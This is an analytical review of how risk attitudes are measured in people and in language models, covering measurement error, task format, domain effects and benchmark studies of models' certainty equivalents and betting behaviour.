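Measurement error lowers correlations, and a single run of a risk task contains a lot of it. The economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv proposed a correction that uses two versions of each task, with each version serving as an instrument for the other. It assumes that a person's score on each version is their true attitude plus an error, and that the two errors are independent. Only the true attitude can then make the two scores correlate, so their correlation gives the task's reliability. Among 819 students, the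 correction raised the correlations between four measures from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied the same correction to 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. The participants completed three types of price list. In a fourth task, they divided €75 between an earlier, certain payment and a later one that sometimes had only a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of arriving.

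 They also rated their willingness to take risks in general, with money, in their career and with their health.

| Measures compared | Raw correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists with each other | 0.29–0.45 | 0.60–0.88 |
| Price lists with the savings task | 0.20–0.22 | 0.30–0.39 |
| Self-reports with each other | 0.35–0.62 | 0.53–0.94 |
| Self-reports with tasks | 0.07–0.26 | 0.11–0.39 |

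The correction roughly doubled the correlations between price lists, which implies that about half of the variation in a price-list score was noise. It changed the correlations between price lists and the savings task much less. Even the highest of these was only 0.39 after correction, so the two tasks share only about 15% of their real variation. The correction also can't remove an error that both versions of a task share, such as one caused by a layout that draws people towards the middle row.

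Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason risk measures agree poorly. They examined why the correlation between measures varies from pair to pair. Whether both measures concerned the same domain accounted for 11.2% of the variation, and whether they were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%. Reliability accounted for less than 1%.

But noise that lowered all the correlations by a similar proportion would hardly show up in this analysis. The behavioural tasks in their data have an average reliability of only 0.25, so two tasks that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at about 0.25, not far above the actual average of 0.20. Self-reports have a reliability of 0.61, so their correlation with tasks could be as high as √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, but it is actually about 0.1 or less. On this rough calculation, noise could explain most of the disagreement between tasks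 in these surveys, but not the gap between tasks and self-reports.

Noise explains less of the disagreement in the Basel and Berlin data. The tasks had an average retest correlation of 0.46, so they could have correlated far more strongly than 0.08. When Frey and colleagues corrected for reliability, the correlations rose, but the gap between tasks and the other measures remained. Their tasks were also more varied than those in the surveys, where nearly all the behavioural measures concerned money. Noise therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between similar tasks, but much less of it between dissimilar ones.

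### Confusion

Participants may also misunderstand a task or answer carelessly. *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* (Goossens, Knoef and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,601 members of the pension fund for the Dutch construction industry. They chose from a menu of four hypothetical pensions, made five choices between a safer and a riskier pension, and divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The rank correlation was 0.46 between the first two tasks and 0.01 between the third task and each of the others.

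The researchers then simulated 10,000 people with known values of r, the risk-aversion parameter, and had some of them answer at random. When 50% of the answers in each task were random, the simulated group was about as inconsistent as the real one. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation for the inconsistency, since many of the real participants may have been confused or may not have known their own preferences.

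A matching simulation does not establish that confusion was the cause. If a different half of the members had answered at random in each task, even two perfect measures of the same attitude would have correlated at only about 0.25, below the 0.46 between the first two tasks. The third task contained no risk, because both payments were certain. Estimating r from it requires assuming that the same curve governs a person's attitude to risk and their willingness to shift money over time. The two correlations of 0.01 may mean that this assumption is wrong rather than that anyone was confused.

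Garagnani's two online experiments, each with about 400 people, provide better evidence of confusion. Around 30% of participants switched back and forth in the price list, and more than a third put exactly nothing, half or everything into the risky asset in the investment task. The measures from the two tasks were essentially uncorrelated, at 0.01 in one experiment and −0.05 in the other. But the correlations were close to zero even among participants who switched only once in the price list.

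Holzmeister and Stefan tested their 198 students on numeracy and on their understanding of each task. Neither score was significantly related to how consistent a student was across tasks. If confusion were the main cause of the inconsistency, students who understood the tasks best should have been noticeably more consistent.

Practice could also reduce confusion. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students make a choice, play 24 unpaid rounds with real dice, and choose again. They used two menus of gambles and two price lists. Students who made mistakes recording their results in the price-list rounds were more likely to become more cautious afterwards, but this did not happen with the simpler menus. A cautious score on a complicated task may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the task. But the sample was small, and only 72 students completed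 both of their assigned tasks correctly.

### The mechanics of the tasks

Two tasks can give different results even when nobody makes a mistake, because each task can introduce its own bias. In lecture slides on the puzzle, Crosetto distinguishes this task-specific bias from random measurement error. He and Filippin had earlier studied such biases by simulating how people with known preferences would complete each task, so any difference between the r they assigned and the r they estimated from the simulated choices was due to the task itself.

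Goossens and colleagues' pension tasks show how large these effects can be. The menu has four options, and the researchers assign the most cautious one an r of 5.5. The series of five choices can give values up to 22.7, and the average member scored 8.91. The menu cannot record values above 5.5, so a consistent person with an r of 15 would appear to have changed their attitude between the tasks.

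Range limits and coarse options do not fully explain why results differ between tasks. According to Holzmeister and Stefan, Crosetto and Filippin still found substantial differences between four tasks after allowing for errors specific to each task. As possible reasons, they noted that some tasks offer a sure payoff, which may bring in loss aversion, and that some ask for one choice from a menu while others ask for a series of choices. These features should not affect someone who maximises expected utility, but they could influence a person who constructs a preference on the spot.

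If the format of a task shapes people's answers, tasks that share a format should agree better. Two studies that Bokern and colleagues review fit this prediction. Galizzi and colleagues (2016) gave 661 British adults two price lists with different stakes. Answers to the two lists correlated at 0.67, while correlations between different kinds of task ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Menkhoff and Sakha (2017) found a correlation of 0.44 between two menus of gambles in 760 rural Thai households, but only 0.03 to 0.10 between different kinds of task.

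### Choices that people recognise as different

Holzmeister and Stefan's students made four decisions: how many boxes to collect in the bomb task, when to switch from a gamble to a sure amount, when to switch in a Holt-Laury price list, and which gamble to take from a menu. Rank correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. The ranges of the risk-aversion parameter r implied by a student's choices overlapped in an average of 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks. People who picked each option with equal probability would be expected to have 1.3 overlaps. The researchers got close to 2.8 when they simulated people by drawing each of the four choices independently from the students' actual choices.

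Average risk aversion also changed with the task. The estimated r was 0.39 for the menu, 0.60 for the price list, 0.63 for the bomb task and 0.84 for the choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The students' riskiness ratings reflected these differences, so Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that it is misleading to call the students' behaviour inconsistent.

This result counts against the idea that people aim for one level of risk and miss it by accident. It is weaker evidence about why they aim for different levels. A student can know that an option on the menu is risky and still choose it because of how the menu presents the options. The ratings also match the choices mainly in the averages for each task, so each student's answers could still contain a good deal of noise.

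Each of these explanations accounts for a different part of the disagreement. Noise and confusion lower all the correlations, and mechanical limits distort the values of r. The disagreement that remains after correction, especially between tasks with different formats, looks more like people responding to the particular task, which is close to what Pedroni and colleagues proposed.

### From one domain to another

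Most behavioural tasks are about money, so they can't show whether a cautious investor is also a cautious driver. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) developed the first version of DOSPERT to find out. The American students they surveyed were not consistently cautious or bold across financial, health, recreational, ethical and social decisions. Differences between domains were related mainly to how risky and beneficial the students thought each activity was, and less to how they felt about a given amount of perceived risk.

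Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found that a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation in answers to the German household survey, in which about 22,000 people rated their willingness to take risks in general, while driving, with money, in sport and leisure, in their career and with their health. That is three times the share of R in the Basel and Berlin data, but the survey used nearly identical questions with the same scale, one after another, while R was based on 39 very different measures.

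The corrected correlations in Bokern and colleagues' Dutch sample also suggest that risk attitudes have both a common component and domain-specific parts. General willingness to take risks correlated at 0.94 with willingness to take financial risks but only 0.53 with willingness to take health risks. People may think mainly of money when asked about risk in general.

Holzmeister and Stefan tested whether domains could explain the disagreement between tasks. They asked students whether each task made them think of investment, gambling or insurance. Students' choices were no more consistent between tasks they linked to the same domain than between other tasks. The test was crude because students had only three labels to choose from, but the result suggests that a task's format matters even when its domain does not change.

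Insurance records avoid artificial tasks, because customers pay for their choices. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, so choosing a low deductible at a high price indicates risk aversion. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that one level of risk aversion explained both choices, and many households were more risk-averse about their homes. This conclusion depends on households knowing how likely they are to make a claim, because a family that overestimates the chance of a burglary will also choose a low deductible.

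A later study found that households keep their rank in risk aversion across insurance choices with similar stakes, but their level of risk aversion can still differ between those choices. Einav and colleagues similarly found that Alcoa employees' choices of health, drug, dental and disability insurance had a clear common component, but these choices were much less closely related to how the employees invested their retirement savings.

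### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

A measure that disagrees with other measures could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. Charness and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,122 people from a representative Dutch sample. Each person completed one of several tasks, including a price list, the investment task and a menu of gambles. According to Bokern and colleagues, most of the tasks were related to behaviour in other laboratory games, and the simpler tasks did better than the complex ones. None of the tasks was significantly related to any of six kinds of financial or occupational behaviour that participants reported, such as saving and self-employment.

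Bokern and colleagues had better data on behaviour, because Statistics Netherlands could link their participants to official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Participants also reported how closely they followed social distancing advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take risks, corrected for measurement error.

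| Measure | Owning investments (percentage points) | Being self-employed (percentage points) | Social distancing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: in general | +5 | +8 | −0.11 |
| Self-report: money | +11 | +9 | −0.16 |
| Self-report: career | +2 (not significant) | +12 | −0.07 |
| Self-report: health | +1 (not significant) | +6 | −0.29 |
| Price list with sure amounts | +2 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) | −0.14 |
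| Savings task | +1 (not significant) | +2 | −0.07 |

For each kind of behaviour, the self-report from the same domain was the best predictor. An increase of 11 points is large when only 30% of the participants' households owned investments. The health result is weaker evidence, because a person who likes to appear careful could give careful answers to both questions. Official records don't have this weakness, and self-reports still predicted them much better than tasks did.

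Confusion may partly explain why the tasks did so badly. Among the 1,114 participants who made no errors and gave the instructions the highest rating for clarity, the link between task scores and owning investments rose from 1 or 2 percentage points to between 5 and 10 for the savings task and two of the price lists. The other relationships improved little. Schneider and Sutter also suggest that measurement error may explain the mixed results on risk aversion and behaviour outside the laboratory, but in the Dutch data, correcting for it mostly enlarged relationships that were already significant.

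Risk tasks do not even predict choices between lotteries very well. Garagnani estimated each participant's risk parameter r from one task and used it to predict 32 other lottery choices. Estimates from the price list and the investment task predicted 67% to 70% of the choices correctly, and estimates from the menu of gambles predicted 61%. Assuming that everyone was risk-neutral predicted about 65%.

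### A standard for language models

Language models could be as consistent as people on risk measures and still not be very consistent. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites common thresholds of 0.5 for the correlation between two measures of the same thing and 0.8 for the correlation between repeated tests. For people's scores on behavioural tasks, the correlations usually fall below both thresholds. If scores on two tasks correlated at 0.2 across a group of language models, the models would be about as consistent as people, but using one score to predict the other would reduce the typical error by only 2% compared with guessing the group average. At 0.5 the reduction would be about 13%.

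Results from two price lists can correlate strongly because people can use the same strategy on both, so researchers need tasks with different formats before they can claim that a model's risk attitudes are consistent across tasks. The economists Loomes and Pogrebna advise researchers who study people to pick a measure that closely resembles the decision they want to understand, and ideally to use at least two procedures. For a model that will give advice on insurance, a set of insurance decisions is therefore a better starting point than a coin flip for tokens.

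Self-reports may not work as well for models as they do for people. If Frey and colleagues are right, people answer questions about their risk-taking well because they remember what they have done. A model that starts each conversation without a record of its earlier choices has no such memories, so researchers have to compare its self-reports with its behaviour before relying on them.

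## Standard risk tasks given to many models

A general risk attitude should be visible in tasks with different formats. Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five such tasks and concluded that each model has a stable "risk persona" that holds across tasks and across amounts of money. Their results support stability across amounts of money much better than stability across tasks.

The tasks were the self-description, the self-rating from 0 to 10, the bet out of $10, the menu of six gambles, and the choice between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond. The models ranged from SmolLM-360M, with 360 million parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

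The models' answers varied widely. Google's Gemma-2-9B never bet anything, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet an average of $9.56. On the menu, ChatGLM-6B always took the sure payment and Gemma-7B always took the riskiest gamble. This spread should make a shared risk attitude easier to detect than in a group of near-neutral models.

### Larger stakes

Ouyang and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with 10 and 100 times as much money and ranked the models from most to least cautious each time. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new ranking that the original ranking explains.

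| Task | 10 times the money | 100 times the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a risky asset | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Menu of six gambles | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Index fund or Treasury bond | 0.73 | 0.95 |

These values correspond to correlations of 0.67 to 0.97, so the models largely kept their order. But the prompts differ only in the amounts, so this is closer to a test of repeatability than of consistency across tasks. In the index fund question, models answer on a scale from 0 to 10 regardless of how much money they have, so a model that ignores the amount will give the same answer each time. The ranking changed more when the money rose tenfold than when it rose a hundredfold, which suggests that some of the changes had little to do with the size of the stakes.

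The first claim of stability had even less evidence. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) asked 30 models to describe their risk attitude and to choose how much of $10 to bet on an even chance of doubling or losing the bet. The self-descriptions predicted the bets, including when the stakes were 10 and 50 times as large. But the average gain from this bet is zero, so a risk-averse agent should bet nothing and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer one amount over another.

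### From self-descriptions to choices

To test consistency across tasks, Ouyang and colleagues used the models' self-descriptions to predict their scores in the other four tasks. They counted how many of a model's 100 answers were "risk-loving" and how many were "risk-averse". Each coefficient below is the change in score associated with replacing one "risk-neutral" answer with a "risk-loving" or "risk-averse" one.

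| Task | Risk-loving answers | Risk-averse answers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0–10 | +0.0364 | −0.0121 (10% level) | 0.409 |
| Bet, in dollars | +0.8183 | +0.1187 (not significant) | 0.605 |
| Menu of gambles | −0.0018 (not significant) | −0.0064 | 0.441 |
| Index fund, 0–10 | +0.0105 (not significant) | −0.0155 | 0.280 |

The first coefficient implies that a model that always calls itself risk-loving will rate its willingness to take risks about 3.6 points higher than a similar model that always calls itself risk-neutral. All the significant coefficients have the expected sign, which is some evidence of consistency. But "risk-loving" answers do not predict choices from the menu or the index fund question, and "risk-averse" answers do not predict the bet.

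The R² values are weak evidence about self-descriptions because the regressions also control for the base model, the number of parameters and the temperature. The last three regressions also control for stake size. The bet regression combines bets out of $10, $100 and $1,000, so stake size alone could explain much of the variation.

Temperature is a stronger predictor of menu choices than self-description. An increase in temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 is associated with a menu score 1.4 higher and a self-rating 1.5 points lower. The difference in menu score is more than twice that between a model that always calls itself risk-neutral and one that always calls itself risk-averse. Since most models ran at their default settings, the association with temperature may reflect other differences between the models, but the association with self-description has the same problem.

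Even if self-descriptions predicted results on every task, those results might not be consistent with one another. If self-descriptions correlated at 0.3 with results on each of two tasks, the correlation between the two sets of results could be anything from −0.82 to 1.

### Do the tasks agree?

A more direct test is to correlate the tasks with one another. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the average scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for the 50 models.

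| | Self-rating | Bet | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.20 | | |
| Menu | 0.12 | −0.09 | |
| Index fund | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With 50 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation between the self-rating and the index fund question reaches this. The six correlations average 0.17, about as low as those between different risk measures in people. But each score here is an average of 100 answers, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

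Errors from prompt wording could explain more. The results at different stakes give a rough idea of their size, since changing the amounts also changes the prompt slightly. If we treat the correlations between stakes as reliabilities, two tasks that measured the same attitude should correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8, but the three choice tasks correlate at 0.21 or less.

Some of the data also look wrong. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have identical means and standard deviations in three tasks. The standard deviations for ChatGLM2-6B and Yi-6B-Chat in the betting task are too large for bets between $0 and $10, so either these models sometimes bet more than they had or the figures are mistaken. Such errors could hide a real correlation. But the correlations between the three choice tasks are also close to zero (−0.07, −0.08 and −0.11) among the 13 closed models, which include the most capable ones.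 Thirteen models are too few, however, to rule out a moderate positive relationship.

A model can answer each task consistently and still show different risk attitudes across tasks. RakutenAI-7B-chat gave the same answer all 100 times in every task. It called itself risk-neutral, bet only $1 of its $10, chose the fifth of the six gambles and put 8 out of 10 in the index fund. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet nearly everything but mostly chose the second or third gamble on the menu, which implies an r of at least 0.71. No single r explains both choices, even if we assume the model has the same background wealth in both tasks.

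The two self-reports also conflict. Eleven models called themselves risk-averse in at least 95% of their answers, but eight of them rated their willingness to take risks above 5 out of 10. Zephyr-7B-Beta called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers, yet gave itself the highest rating of any model, 8.11.

The levels of risk aversion do not match either. GPT-4o called itself risk-neutral in 98.86% of its answers. A risk-neutral agent would choose the fifth or sixth gamble, but GPT-4o's average choice was 2.73. Its average bet was $3.39, whereas a risk-neutral agent would bet everything or nothing, depending on whether it thought the winnings included the original bet.

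OpenAI's o1-preview may have read the prompt both ways. Its average bet was $4.10, with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is close to the largest possible for bets between $0 and $10, so it must have bet almost everything or almost nothing nearly every time. A risk-neutral model that switched between the two readings would bet this way, and its average would look like moderate caution.

### A questionnaire and fitted utility curves

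Which of two models appears more cautious can also depend on the task. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to predict text, and two were versions of these further trained to follow instructions. The other two specialised in mathematics and reasoning.

The models first answered the Grable-Lytton questionnaire, which financial planners use to assess clients. It has 13 multiple-choice questions, and higher total scores mean greater risk tolerance. In one question, a game-show contestant can take $1,000, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option scores highest, but it also has the highest expected value, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it too.

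All six models scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which Wang and colleagues classify as average. They describe the models as risk-neutral, but an average score on the questionnaire does not establish risk neutrality, because an average client may well be risk-averse.

The models then chose between pairs of lotteries with random prizes and probabilities. Wang and colleagues fitted several kinds of utility function to each model's choices and checked how well each function predicted choices left out of the fitting. Guessing would be right about half the time.

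| Model | Questionnaire score | Choices predicted by the best utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 60.1% |

Instruction training made both base models more predictable. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was the least predictable, but Wang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens (pieces of words), which left it little room to reason. Their published comparison also omits a baseline that always picks the option with the higher expected value, so we can't tell how much the fitted risk aversion improves the predictions.

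Of the two instruction-trained models, Qwen is more cautious than Llama in the questionnaire but less cautious in the lotteries, where its fitted risk-aversion parameter is 0.56, compared with 3.53 for Llama. An agent with Qwen's value would find an even chance of $100 or $200 as good as a sure $145, while one with Llama's value would accept about $123. On Holt and Laury's scale, Qwen is "risk averse" and Llama is far into the "stay in bed" range.

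Qwen's value comes from the CRRA function and Llama's from Epstein-Zin utility, which separates aversion to risk from willingness to shift money over time. The two values are still comparable because, for a single lottery without delays, both formulas rank the options by the same certainty equivalent if they have the same risk-aversion parameter. The CRRA function predicted only 55.8% of Llama's choices. Since it can produce the same ranking as Epstein-Zin, this low figure probably reflects a problem with the fitting.

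The value for Qwen is less certain because several of the published figures for its base and instruction-trained versions are identical, which suggests a copying error. The reversal is a reason to doubt that either task measures a general risk attitude, but two models are too few to estimate how often it happens.

### Betting on boxes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 120 people on the Cambridge Gambling Task. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, which are split between red and blue in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin and decides how much to bet.

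All five models almost always chose the more common colour, but the amounts they bet differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90% at every split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. People bet about 25% when the odds were poor and much more as the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets less, though Gemini's rose noticeably at the best odds.

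If a correct guess wins the amount bet and a wrong one loses it, betting on the more common colour has a positive expected value at every split, so a risk-neutral player always bets the maximum. Li and colleagues describe o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as strongly risk-seeking, but the models' high bets are also close to what a risk-neutral player would bet.

A risk-averse player should bet more as the odds improve. With log utility and no other wealth, the best bet is 20% of the player's money at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. A player who always bets 45% would seem to have an r of about 0.42 at 6:4 and 2.27 at 9:1. Steady, moderate bets like GPT-4o's therefore do not imply a steady risk attitude, even within one task.

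The same five models also played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and learn from experience which decks pay best. Statistical models fitted to their choices indicated that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, even though these two made the largest bets on the boxes. The two results do not strictly conflict, because sensitivity to losses during learning is different from risk aversion with known odds.

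Three of the models also appear in Ouyang and colleagues' study, although the exact versions may differ.

| Model | Bet on boxes | Bet out of $10 | Menu, 1–6 | Index fund, 0–10 | Self-rating, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 60% | $9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 | 5.30 |
| GPT-4o | generally below 50% | $3.39 | 2.73 | 6.71 | 5.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | typically below 30% | $4.44 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

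Claude bets the most in both betting tasks, which may mean that models, like people, behave more consistently across similar tasks. Gemini is the most cautious of the three in the box and menu tasks but the boldest in the index fund question and the self-rating, although the models differ only slightly on the index fund question.

Older models behaved even more erratically in the balloon game. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2, and found that they tended to take either no risks or to risk everything. The base and chat versions of the largest Llama 2 model earned similar scores with opposite strategies. The temperature setting of 0 may partly explain these extremes, because it can make a small change in preference look like a complete reversal.

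### A game with infinite expected value

All the models in these comparisons now have successors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models released between December 2024 and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of these have since been replaced too, but they are much closer to current models than GPT-4o is.

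The researchers used variations of the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each further toss is half as likely to happen but doubles the prize, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. Because there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected value is infinite. People still offer only small amounts to play.

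At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models also made finite bids, with a median of $10. If utility depends only on the prize, a bid of $10 implies an r of about 0.22, or slight risk aversion.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. An agent with an r of 0.22 should lower its bid slightly, to about $9.50, because the shorter game can only be worse. Instead, 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value. At least 11 models must therefore have offered more for the limited game than for the unlimited one, which no consistent attitude to risk can justify.

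A decision rule explains this better than a risk attitude does. The models seem to bid the expected value when it is finite and a small, plausible number when it is not. The prompt may have suggested that number, because it asked for an amount in dollars "(e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)". The median bid was $10 at a temperature of 0.7 and $20 at a temperature of 0.

Stating the player's wealth also had a large effect. When told the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid close to the full amount. An agent with log utility and $10,000 would pay only about $14 to play once. Describing the player as a farm produce sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager had much less effect, although these jobs also imply different levels of wealth. At a temperature of 0.7, only six models raised their bids steadily with the occupation's income.

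Huang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most of the models and asked for only a number. A model allowed to reason first might work out that the shorter game cannot be worth more. But they used the same restrictions in both versions of the game, so the restrictions do not explain why the models bid cautiously in one and bid the full expected value in the other.

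## The same gamble with different wording, stakes and beneficiaries

Two risk tasks usually differ in several ways at once, so when a model is cautious in one and bold in the other, we can't tell which difference mattered. Mikaelson and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one feature of a single gamble at a time. They tested nine recent models, varying the wording of the gamble, the amounts, who receives the payoff and what the payoff can buy.

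### A ladder of sure amounts

Every gamble in the benchmark has two equally likely outcomes, and the model chooses between the gamble and a range of guaranteed amounts, one at a time. In the token game, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and a curve fitted to the model's repeated answers gives its certainty equivalent (CE).

Any score from 9.5 to 10.5 in this game is compatible with risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option when a sure 10 tokens equals the gamble's expected value (EV). Such a model would score about 9.5 if it always took the sure option at the tie, 10 if it picked at random, and about 10.5 if it always gambled. Risk-neutral models usually take the sure option, and the 95% interval around the resulting score runs from 9.02 to 9.98.

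The benchmark uses only even odds, so it can't show how a model treats a small chance of a very large loss. Mikaelson and colleagues call this a limitation because such cases matter most for safety.

### Rewording the token game

To test repeatability, the team changed details that should not affect a real preference. They swapped the order of the options, asked for the answer as a letter, free text or structured data, and showed the eleven sure amounts together or in separate calls. They also wrote 37 structural and 31 semantic variants of the prompt. The structural variants keep the information but change its form, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50%", putting the options in a table, or using the voice of a lawyer, a drill sergeant or a game-show host. The semantic variants add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

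The table gives the largest difference in CE, in tokens, between versions of the prompt. Grok 4.6 is a model from the company xAI.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
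| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show Opus 5 as the least stable model. It has the highest number in every row, and a higher number means less stability. Their text, however, calls Opus 5 substantially more stable than the other models.

The zeros for the other three models are impressive, but in the last two rows they cover only the 80% of variants whose results differed least, so about seven structural and six semantic variants could have had a large effect without changing these figures.

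Some of the semantic variants also give a model a reason to change its answer. In one, the tokens convert to compute credits for the model, and in another they determine its place on a leaderboard. The same team later treats similar information as a real change to the task, so part of Opus 5's shift of 0.907 may be a sensible response to what the tokens are worth. Its shift of almost a whole token when the options swap places is harder to justify.

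OpenAI's models became much steadier between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, with a few exceptions, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones. The models also moved towards risk neutrality. The full-size model's average CE was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models moved less consistently. The smallest size fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

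Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini, which has a certainty equivalent (CE) of 10.02, as risk-seeking. But a risk-neutral model that chose at random when the options were tied would have almost the same CE.

The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once or explained their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make expected values easier to compare, which fits the team's suspicion that newer models are steady because they calculate them.

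### From $10 to $10 million

A model that gives the same answer to every rewording may still change its answer when the amounts change. In a dollar version of the game, the gamble pays either half or one and a half times its EV, so $5 or $15 at an EV of $10. The team raised the EV from $10 to $10 million and offered 41 sure amounts at each level, in steps of 2.5% of the EV. Because these steps are finer than those in the token game, a risk-neutral model that takes the sure option at a tie appears to give up only 1.25% of the EV, rather than 5%.

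The premiums below are the share of the expected value that a model gives up to avoid the gamble, so a positive premium means risk aversion.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
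| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The worst outcome is half the EV, so a sensible premium cannot exceed 50%. At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 values an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $7.6 million. The prompt states the gamble's EV, so a failure to calculate it does not explain the four cautious models' answers.

If a model's choices showed constant relative risk aversion and depended only on the payoffs, its premium would be the same percentage at every level of stakes. Instead, the implied risk-aversion parameter, r, rises from about 0.4 to 1.1 for Gemini and Opus 5, and from about 0.7 to 1.9 for Sonnet 5.

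Utility over total wealth does not fit these three models either. Someone with log utility and $100,000 would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and about 13% of the expected value to avoid the $10 million one. The premium on the larger gamble is similar to Gemini's, but a 5% premium on a $10 gamble is far too large for anyone with savings. GPT-5.6's rise from zero to 8% is closer to this pattern.

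Holt and Laury found that people also become more cautious as real stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating people, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake, but they have no evidence to decide between the two explanations. Either way, a fund manager who tests GPT-5.6 on small sums will see a risk-neutral model and may later find it cautious with larger ones.

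The result for the two apparently neutral models depends on the prompt. In a separate set of gambles with no story, both the EV (from $4 to $200) and the spread varied. Scores run from 0 (the gamble's worst outcome) to 1 (its best), and 0.5 is neutral. Llama 4 Maverick stayed above about 0.46 up to $10 million in the first experiment, but in this set it scored 0.31 for an even chance of $400 or nothing. Qwen3-8B scored 0 when the gamble could pay nothing, because it took every sure amount on the ladder. The first experiment's prompt stated the EV and asked for an explanation before the answer, which may have pushed both models towards neutrality.

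Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was the most sensitive to the amounts in the bare gambles. It valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at about $2.75, and an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65, so its risk premium rose from 31% to 68% of the expected value. Yet when it played the 20-token game for itself, its certainty equivalent was 9.50 and it looked perfectly risk-neutral.

### Playing for someone else

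Next, Mikaelson and colleagues kept the 20-token gamble and changed who received the tokens, which had no use outside the game. The model played for itself, for a human or for another AI system. When it played for someone else, the researchers prompted it to estimate what that person or system would prefer.

| Model | CE for itself | CE for a human | CE for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
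| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
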